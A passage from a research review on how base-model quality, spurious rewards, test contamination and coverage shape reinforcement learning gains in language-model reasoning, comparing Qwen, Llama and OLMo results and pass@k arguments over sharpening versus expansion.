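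Extra length alone did not help Llama, which stayed at about 30–35% whether the examples contained an empty chain of thought or a long row of placeholder tokens. The empty examples also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the useful behaviours.

Pretraining data could also supply the four behaviours. Gandhi and colleagues sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, into those that showed the behaviours and those that hardly did. They had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups as questions with reasoning and answers, then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on the behaviour-rich documents performed about as well as Qwen, while the other improved little. Llama's original pretraining had used about 9 trillion tokens, so roughly a millionth as much text was enough to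 change how it responded to reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence of a cause, because the control version was trained on the same amount of mathematical text in the same format. But Countdown rewards trial and error more than most tasks do, so other tasks may favour a different mix of behaviours. When Llama had learned all four, reinforcement learning on Countdown strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two.

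### Rewards from a coin toss

In June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues, a different team from the one that introduced GRPO, published *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra mathematical pretraining, using rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH.

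| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

The coin toss gave each solution a reward of 1 with probability one half, regardless of what the solution contained. Even so, it produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Llama 3 models and OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly gained little or got worse with rewards like the coin toss. The OLMo models improved clearly only when the rewards were correct.

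Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to what they called code reasoning. In 65% of its solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program and then predicted its output, although it couldn't run code. These solutions were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with any of the rewards in the table increased the use of code at first, and random rewards eventually raised it to about 95%. Across the rewards, problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code accounted for 58% of the total gain.

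The researchers could get much of this improvement without training by making the model begin each solution with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. Using more code helps only a model that already reasons well in code. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also did worse with code, and nearly all its gain from training came from switching back to ordinary language.

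Code reasoning explains only part of the gain. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from solutions containing Python, rewarding the answer format no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding wrong answers still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. They suggest that many wrong answers came from mostly sound reasoning, and that training also reduced habits such as repetition.

### How noise can push in one direction

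Random rewards should cancel out, because they encourage and discourage every kind of solution equally often. Shao and colleagues proposed that GRPO's limit on the size of an update, called clipping, upsets this balance. If the limit stops a token's probability from rising by more than 20% of its old value, a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%, while a token at 90% can't reach the limit because it has only 10 percentage points left to gain. The limit therefore blocks more of the increases for rare tokens, and the model drifts towards what it already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes solutions in code.

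When they removed the limit, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although individual runs still rose or fell by chance. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects that explanation and attributes them to the model's initial accuracy. A more accurate model writes fewer wrong solutions that could earn a reward by accident, so random rewards do less damage. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, the question remains open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

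### Leaked test problems and low starting scores

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered a simpler explanation, that Qwen had already been trained on the test problems. They gave models the beginning of a MATH-500 problem and had them continue it. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question with "2^24 a perfect nth power?" and gave the correct answer, 7.

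Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model could do this for any problem in a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which was too recent to be in their pretraining data. Qwen's pretraining data therefore evidently included many of the MATH-500 problems. Based on this, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with random rewards makes the model retrieve memorized answers.

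Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the random-reward study, suggested in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that Qwen's developers may have trained on copies of test questions with different numbers, a milder form of contamination. This would fit the observation that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when researchers changed the numbers in a familiar problem but stopped using code when they retold it as a different story.

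*Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that the leaks affect test problems, whereas its own training problems do not appear in Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. The objection still stands, because a model trained on new problems can still recall leaked test answers.

Qwen's starting scores were also too low because researchers usually wrapped questions in a chat template, a set of markers for the user's and the model's turns. The base model had not learned this format and scored much better without it. In a replication by Wu and colleagues, much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it could already reach without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post from the team behind the random-reward study, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without training, close to the 21.4-point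 gain from random rewards.

The gains from correct rewards held up better on new problems. Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions with random numbers, which Qwen could not have memorised. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. In the original study by Shao and colleagues, correct rewards also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, which was newer than the models' training data. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Whether correct rewards add abilities or only make existing ones more reliable is a separate dispute.

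The Countdown experiments also survive this criticism. Leaks in Qwen's data can't explain why Llama improved after a small change to its own training.

### Random rewards without leaked problems

Wu and colleagues concluded that the gains from random rewards came from contamination rather than mathematical strength, but later experiments show that this explanation is too simple. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 saved at different points in pretraining. They used newly generated arithmetic word problems so that the model could not simply recall the answers.

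An OLMo 2 checkpoint saved shortly after mid-training began rose from 13.5% to an average of about 40% over eight runs with random rewards. Four runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, while the others did far worse. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three gained more than 10 points. So random rewards can help a model other than Qwen without leaked problems, but unreliably, which is compatible with the instability Wu and colleagues observed.

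Mao and colleagues also tested whether the quality of the solutions explains the gains. They trained two copies of the model, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same solutions with the same random rewards. When the earlier copy had written the solutions, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later copy gained 4.5. When the later copy had written them, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points and the later copy gained 13.7. The later copy must therefore have differed in how it responded to training, as well as in the solutions it wrote.

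In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. A model can hardly learn arithmetic from meaningless questions and random rewards, so training probably made it use an existing ability more consistently. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it may only have learned a better way of producing answers.

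### Training on eight problems or a faulty answer key

Qwen and Llama models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause of Qwen's larger gains. A better test is to change Llama, which the OctoThinker project did through mid-training, the late stage of pretraining on selected data. According to Wu and colleagues, the project found that high-quality mathematical text substantially improved Llama models, both before and after reinforcement learning.

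Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, examined such changes under harder conditions. They first compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. For each model, they kept only the training problems it solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so every model had something to learn from.

The table shows results for the models when trained on only eight maths problems. The second column gives the step at which the training reward came within 1% of its highest value. The other columns give the gain up to that point, in percentage points. AMC is another American maths competition, and SCP-Hard is a set of science problems.

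| Model | Steps until reward levelled off | MATH-500 | AMC | SCP-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 18.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 3.9 |

Llama mastered the eight training problems fastest but improved least on the tests, despite having twice as many parameters as the Qwen models. The MATH-500 column probably exaggerates the difference. Qwen had already been trained on many of those problems, and as a base model it had more to gain from learning the answer format than Llama, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Even training on graph puzzles raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21 points. The general-purpose Qwen model also gained more than Llama on SCP-Hard, which is a fairer comparison because Rahman and colleagues selected problems that each model had solved exactly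 once in 16 attempts.

The gap between Qwen and Llama widened when the researchers replaced some correct answers in the training data with the model's most common wrong answer. Training still worked for most models when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. Qwen kept its gains in mathematics and science with as many as 70% wrong, while Llama got worse in both subjects when 50% or more were wrong. Qwen also got worse at that level on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

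When training used no answer key, rewarding agreement with the majority answer helped only the maths-specialised Qwen models. Rewarding a model's confidence in its own answers eventually made performance collapse in every case.

### Why learning quickly was a bad sign

A model can earn full reward on eight problems by learning to solve them or by memorising the answer to each. Llama's results suggest that it memorised. On mathematics, its training reward rose almost as fast when most of the answers it was trained on were wrong as when all were right. Sound reasoning would rarely lead to those wrong answers, so Llama must have been learning the answers themselves.

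Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain Llama's failure. This qualifies the finding by Havrilla and colleagues that models with more varied solutions improve more. Rahman and colleagues asked another language model to judge whether the written reasoning supported the final answer. On mathematics, it judged that the reasoning supported the answer in far fewer of Llama's correct solutions than Qwen's. Variety predicted success only when they excluded solutions whose reasoning didn't support the answer.

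Rahman and colleagues then tried to improve the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model before reinforcement learning. They pretrained one copy further on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and left another unchanged. They fine-tuned versions of each on the same 43,500 maths problems, with either long reasoning traces or only the final solutions.

After fine-tuning on reasoning traces, both copies improved when trained on eight problems or on majority votes, though the unchanged copy gained only modestly. When 70% of the answer key was wrong, the unchanged copy gained nothing meaningful. The copy with extra mathematical pretraining did best in all three settings. Fine-tuning without the traces mostly failed, except for a modest gain when the model with extra pretraining learned from the faulty answer key.

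Llama learned from the traces to write reasoning that supported its answers, so a reward for a correct answer could strengthen steps that also work on other problems. Its training reward also took longer to level off. Without the traces, Llama had learned to go straight to a solution, which left little reasoning for the reward to strengthen. The amount of training is unlikely to explain the difference. The traces contained about four times as much text as the final solutions, but the 52 billion tokens of mathematics were far more than either and did not make up for missing traces.

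### What makes a base model strong

Models with equal success rates can improve by very different amounts. Mao and colleagues compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2 that had the same design and number of parameters and differed only in how far their training had progressed. Both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems in the study. After training with the same correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5%, while the best run from the other reached 55%.

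A base model is a strong starting point for reinforcement learning if it succeeds at the task often enough to provide a training signal, and if its successes come from methods that also work on new problems. This depends on the task as well as the model, since Qwen responded well on mathematics but behaved much like Llama on graph puzzles. Size still helps, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama showed more of the useful habits than the 3-billion-parameter version, but the right pretraining gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen more of them than either Llama model. None of these studies compared the benefit of extra mathematical data with that of a larger network, and researchers did not test this directly until 2026.

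A benchmark score is a poor measure of this kind of strength because it can rise if the problems leaked into the training data and fall if the prompt is unfamiliar to the model. A better test is to sample many attempts at new problems and check whether the reasoning in the correct ones is sound.

These results also count partly against the idea that reinforcement learning had to wait for years of progress in pretraining. Llama-3.2-3B needed very little additional text to catch up on Countdown, so a little extra training might also have supplied some of what earlier models lacked. But Llama-3.2-3B had already been pretrained on 9 trillion tokens, and nobody has shown that the additional text would have done the same for a model such as GPT-J.

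## 2025–2026: whether training goes beyond what the base model could already solve

The experiments so far mostly concern how capable a base model must be before reinforcement learning can start to work. The base model may also limit how much reinforcement learning can improve it. If training only makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, better results eventually have to come from better pretraining.

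Researchers call this outcome sharpening. It raises pass@1, but not pass@k when k is large. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from 1% to 80%, a single attempt is much more likely to succeed, but 1,000 attempts would almost certainly have included a correct one even before training. The alternative is expansion, where pass@k also rises at large k because the model now solves problems that it used to fail even after hundreds or thousands of attempts.

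### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on six tests ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on most of these tests and up to 1,024 on AIME. They also tested models on programming and on problems with images.

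The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The DAPO and Oat-Zero models, chosen for their strong AIME results, initially led their base models by nearly 30 points but also eventually fell behind.

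The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

| Training step | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
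| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain on new problems and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. The score on the training problems kept rising, so part of the later drop in pass@256 may come from training too long on a small set of problems.

On AIME 2024, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained by the SimpleRL-Zoo team solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

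With so many attempts, a model could reach the right answer by luck. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 blind guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions that reached the right answer on problems a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. Of the remaining hard problems, the base model had valid solutions to 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model to 4 of 6. The AIME check covers very few problems, but the programming tests, where guessing is hardly possible, showed the same pattern.

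By contrast, the version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from R1 scored well above the base model at every number of attempts, presumably because R1's solutions contained methods the smaller model didn't have.

### Getting more from a base model without training

If training only sharpens the base model's distribution, better sampling from the base model should produce the same gains. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) raised the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power and rescaled the results, so a solution that was twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely.

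The more common way to sharpen a model's output is to lower the sampling temperature, which favours the most likely option for each token separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three solutions with 20% each. Sharpening token by token chooses the first opening 16% of the time, because the second is more likely overall, at 60%. Sharpening complete solutions to the same degree chooses the first opening 84% of the time, because it leads to the most likely single solution.

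Listing every possible solution is impossible, so the method revises a draft. It repeatedly picks a random point, has the model rewrite everything from there, and keeps or rejects the new version depending on the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. On MATH-500, this took about nine times as many tokens as writing one solution. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. HumanEval is a programming test.

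| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpening complete solutions | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on MATH | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The new method came close to GRPO on MATH-500 and kept the base model's advantage when many attempts were allowed. But lowering the sampling temperature alone recovered two thirds of GRPO's gain. These results come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where random rewards also worked well, so they exaggerate how easily a model can improve.

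Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) later got less favourable results in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, where they applied the method to two Qwen3 models and a Llama model. On MATH-500 it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024 and 2025, tested with the Qwen3 models, it brought no consistent gain, and the share of solutions without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. Simple sharpening thus accounts for much of the improvement on some easier tests but fails on harder problems, at least with their 8,192-token limit.

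### Problems gained and problems lost

An average can hide which problems a model solves, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models problem by problem in *The Invisible Leash?*. They counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct, and allowed between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem for the models in this table.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
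|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Chance explains some of this turnover, since a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts may succeed in one test and fail in the next. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and every model had more losses than gains. With this many attempts, lucky guesses also complicate the comparison. Several of these models also started from distilled versions, and later experiments linked sharpening to this kind of earlier fine-tuning.

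Wu, Xuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of problems, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on four of six tests, while supervised fine-tuning did not reduce it on any. On Minerva, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for the fine-tuned model. With 256 attempts, it solved 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for the fine-tuned model and 63.2% for the base model.

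### Longer training and a task that starts at zero

The ProRL models in the table come from an NVIDIA project that aimed to show that prolonged reinforcement learning can produce expansion. Its developers argued that sharpening is typical only in domains where the base model is already well trained. Their recipe penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy and periodically replaces that copy with the current model. This lets training continue without the answers becoming too alike.

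Wu, Xuan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ProRL, found some support for this argument. On three kinds of puzzle, including one about colouring a 20-point network, the first version of ProRL still outperformed its starting model at the largest number of attempts tested. Newly solved problems made up 3.6% of the second version's successes outside mathematics and 0.7% in mathematics. Even outside mathematics, though, it newly solved 39 problems but failed on 113 that its starting model had solved.

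Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a much clearer case of expansion in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They based their puzzles on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build machines that sort robots by the colours on a tape. They invented a programming language for the machines and new types of puzzle, so the model could not have seen solutions in pretraining. In one type, the machine must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, already fine-tuned to follow instructions, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each.

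GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, as the formula for informative groups predicts. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with hardly any fully correct programs. From that point, they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose sharply. The final model solved all the test puzzles.

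Simple arithmetic helps explain this sudden rise. Each step used 768 attempts, so if one in 10,000 was correct at first, a success would turn up about every 13 steps. Each success makes further ones slightly more likely, so progress accelerates, but the success rate stays too low to notice for a long time.

This result shows that reinforcement learning can sometimes solve problems the starting model failed on in 128 attempts. The starting model still needed some minimum ability, because training began to work only after partial credit had given it something to learn from. Partial credit is easier to provide for programs with many test cases than for maths problems with a single answer. All the puzzles in this experiment belonged to one family, so the model may have needed to find only one strategy. In a separate set of programming tasks about bouncing balls, trained models coped with harder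 versions and some new combinations, but did poorly when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

### New combinations of old skills

A model might also learn something new by combining skills it already has. In September 2025, a team led by Lifan Yuan published *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, which tests this with functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if one function reverses a word and another doubles it, a combined task might ask for the word doubled and then reversed. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses 24 of these functions and gives the model only their names, so the model has to remember what each does.

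*Select and Improve* (2026) reports that Yuan's team found reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has individually. But in the paper's own experiments on chains of algebra problems, reinforcement learning extended the model's ability to chains of three to five parts only when earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts.

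*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) is closer to the first result. Its models had to combine memorised information with information in the prompt. When a model had learned each skill separately, reinforcement learning on the combined task kept it ahead at every number of attempts up to 512. When a model had been fine-tuned directly on the combined task without learning the separate skills well enough, reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more likely.

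Training a model on separate skills is usually not enough to teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA*'s (2025) maths experiments, models often scored above 69% on each of two skills after reinforcement learning and still failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on combined tasks, which also improved the individual skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) chains maths problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. Training on pairs raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on chains of three from 58.5% to 78.4%, although sharpening alone can raise average accuracy.

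The structure of a solution matters as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented solutions to the arithmetic puzzle Countdown as trees of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and used tree shapes they had not practised. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones such as a − (b × (c + d)), and still struggled with nesting on the right.

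Combining steps also blurs the line between sharpening and expansion, because the same learning can count as either, depending on the length of the problem. In the earlier table of 20-step problems, raising the accuracy per step from 60% to 90% raises the success rate from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 8. With 128 attempts, the chance of at least one success goes from about 0.5% to nearly 100%, which counts as expansion. On a three-step problem, the same improvement raises the success rate from 22% to 73%. This counts as sharpening, because 128 attempts would almost certainly have included a success before the improvement.

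### The edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how the result depends on problem difficulty. Outsiders don't know exactly what commercial models were trained on, so the researchers pretrained their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO with 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. An answer counted as correct only if every step was also right, which excludes lucky guesses.

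On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever range of problem lengths it trained on. The base model already solved nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model could almost never solve. The largest gain was 42 points. The benefit disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

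They call the productive range the model's edge of competence and argue that it reconciles the two sides. Studies that found sharpening used mostly familiar kinds of mathematics and programming problems, while those that found expansion used artificial tasks that pretraining had hardly covered. They recommend that developers train a model on problems it usually fails but can solve within many attempts, and choose new ones as it improves.

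The model also needed some exposure to the subject matter during pretraining. A second experiment changed the setting of the problems, for instance from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning failed in the new setting when problems from that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When they made up 1%, the model learned to solve problems there with up to 20 operations, even though the ones it had seen in pretraining had only two.

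The reconciliation is plausible but incomplete. On Omni-MATH, Yue and colleagues' base model failed on 31% of the new problems even with 256 attempts, which left plenty to learn, yet reinforcement learning lowered that model's coverage. Perhaps too few of the 2,000 training problems were at the right difficulty, but nobody has repeated the run with a better selection. The artificial problems differ only in length and setting, whereas a hard competition problem may require an idea that can't be learned by practicing on slightly easier ones.

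### Which decisions training changes

In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues addressed the question by inserting individual tokens from a trained model into a base model's solutions. They used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and a version trained with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The base model generated each solution as usual, except where the two models, given the same partial solution, disagreed on the most likely next token. There, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice.

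| Method | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The tokens borrowed from the trained model made up only 4% of the text but recovered 90.5% of the gain. They influenced more than 4% of the text because the base model continued from each of them, and its solutions became almost twice as long. The trained model's opening word, "Alright", recovered about a third of the gain by itself, and later choices contributed more.

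Most of the later replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Some made the model stop and check, as when "Wait" replaced "So" after a total and the solution went on to look for double counting. The researchers tried to imitate this with a rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, but accuracy fell to 4.5%. Training had evidently changed what the model did at particular points, not just how often it stopped to check.

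With 256 attempts per problem, the combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly is not. Using just one of the two models for each whole solution, in proportions that gave about the same pass@1, solved only 61.5%. An 8-billion-parameter pair showed a similar pattern.

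Zhang, Lu and colleagues' results show that a trained model's low pass@256 understates the value of what it has learned. Training produced both the useful decisions and the loss of variety, but the two can be partly separated afterwards. The researchers don't claim that the trained model created solutions the base model could never have written.

### How far pass@k can settle the dispute

A base model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually write any solution. Any claim that training added something new therefore depends on how many attempts the base model was given. If a model fails 128 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. After 16,384 failures, it could still be as high as about 0.02%. Raising a success rate that small to 50% would matter a great deal, even if the base model could already have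 produced the solution.

When correct answers are easy to guess, large values of k also favour models that give more varied answers. In 16 attempts at an AIME problem, the Qwen3 base model gave 9.4 different answers on average and its trained version gave 8.0, so the base model had more chances to be right by accident. Checking the reasoning avoids counting these accidental successes. Zhang, Neubig and Yue did this automatically, but it is hard to do for thousands of solutions to real competition problems.

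The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Sun and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens existing abilities when tasks are easier or the training setup is weaker. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that better exploration, larger training runs or repeated interaction with an environment might go further. Both accept that training makes existing solutions much more reliable, that a pass-or-fail reward provides no learning signal when every attempt fails, and that the starting model strongly influences what training explores. If training adds new abilities mainly at the edge of the model's competence, a better base model moves that edge to harder problems. A weaker model might still reach those problems through several stages of training, given suitable problems for each stage.

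## 2025–2026: the theory of starting success rates, and methods for problems never solved

Coverage, the probability a model gives to good solutions, also has a formal definition. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, compare the base model with an ideal trained model. If the ideal model writes a certain solution half the time and the base model writes it once in 1,000 attempts, the ratio between the two probabilities is 500. The coverage coefficient is the largest such ratio over all problems and solutions:

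C = largest value of π*(y | x) / π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the base model's probability of writing solution y to problem x, and π*(y | x) is the ideal model's probability of writing it. C is roughly the number of attempts the base model needs to produce a good solution by chance, so a small C means good coverage.

### What poor coverage costs

Foster and colleagues keep separate counts of the solutions an algorithm samples and the solutions it sends to be checked, because a check can require an expert or a slow proof checker. They prove a lower bound on the number of samples.

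Suppose only one solution to a problem earns a high reward, and the base model almost never writes it. An algorithm can keep sampling from the base model until that solution appears, which takes about C samples. Or it can try different settings of the trainable parameters, hoping that one of them makes the solution likely, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Unless the algorithm checks at least an eighth of all possible solutions, the number of samples it needs is at least proportional to the smallest of three quantities:

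C, e^(1/(2β)) and e^(β²d/2)

Here d is the number of trainable parameters, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the base model. The middle term appears because a strong penalty keeps even the ideal model close to the base model, which limits how large C can be.

The proof assumes that training only changes the weights on a fixed set of features, as if developers trained only the last layer of a network. In practice, reinforcement learning usually changes every layer. The proof also uses a worst case with a single problem, so the algorithm can't learn from easier ones. It therefore doesn't show that training on many related problems must fail.

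An algorithm can keep the number of checks low even when coverage is poor. Foster and colleagues propose one called SpannerSampling, which samples many solutions from the base model but at first checks a solution only if it differs enough from those already checked. The number of samples it needs still depends on C, but the number of checks doesn't. A better algorithm can thus reduce the feedback needed, but in this setting it can't make up for a base model that almost never writes a good solution.

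Exploring from partial answers can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In the earlier 20-step problem, a model that gets each step right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so C is about a million. At each step, however, the ideal model is only twice as likely as the base model to choose correctly. Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm that returns to saved partial answers, tries different continuations and learns the last steps before the earlier ones. The number of samples it needs depends on this per-step ratio of 2 rather than the ratio for the whole solution.

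This improvement requires the further assumption that the ideal model's choice at each step follows from known features of the partial answer. A puzzle in which a half-finished solution gives no hint of whether it can lead to a correct answer would probably not satisfy this assumption. Foster and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because the number of samples required also depends on other quantities and grows much faster with them than in SpannerSampling.

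### Why predicting text improves coverage

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, not for coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why it tends to improve coverage anyway. They replace the single largest ratio with a coverage profile. For any number N, the profile gives the share of text from the training distribution to which the model assigns at most 1/N of the correct probability:

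Cov_N = probability that π_D(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ N, when y is drawn from π_D

π_D is the distribution the training text comes from. A low value is good, because it means the model misses little.

Suppose solutions in the training text are almost always correct for three kinds of problem. The first kind makes up 60% of all problems, and the model solves it in 50% of its attempts. The second makes up 30%, and the model solves it in 3% of attempts. The third makes up 10%, and the model solves it in 0.01% of attempts. The ratios are about 2, 33 and 10,000. For N = 16 the profile is 40%, because the second and third kinds have ratios above 16. For N = 100 it is 10%, because only the third kind has a ratio above 100. In 100 attempts, the model usually finds a correct solution to a problem of the second kind but not of the third.

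The excess loss, meaning the model's average loss above the lowest possible value, is the average logarithm of the same ratios, about 2.4 in this example. If the model's success rate on the third kind fell from one in 10,000 to one in a trillion, the excess loss would rise to about 4.2, yet the model's score with 100 attempts would hardly change. Average loss can therefore be a poor guide to what a model can solve with repeated sampling, because it depends heavily on how low the success rate is where the model would fail anyway.

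When Chen and colleagues trained models on graph puzzles, the loss fell steadily but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than the loss did. The excess loss also grew in proportion to the length of the solutions, while coverage stayed about the same. These results qualify the earlier finding by Yuan and colleagues that pretraining loss tracks mathematical performance better than model size does. Loss may work well for comparing quite different models but still mislead a developer choosing between two similar checkpoints.

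Coverage improves during pretraining because the loss is logarithmic. When a model gives a training example at most 1/N of the correct probability, its loss on that example is at least log N higher than a perfect model's. A model that misses many examples this badly can't have the lowest total loss, so training leads to models that miss few. Chen and colleagues prove that the share of examples missed this badly shrinks as training data grows, and that the bound doesn't depend directly on the length of the text.

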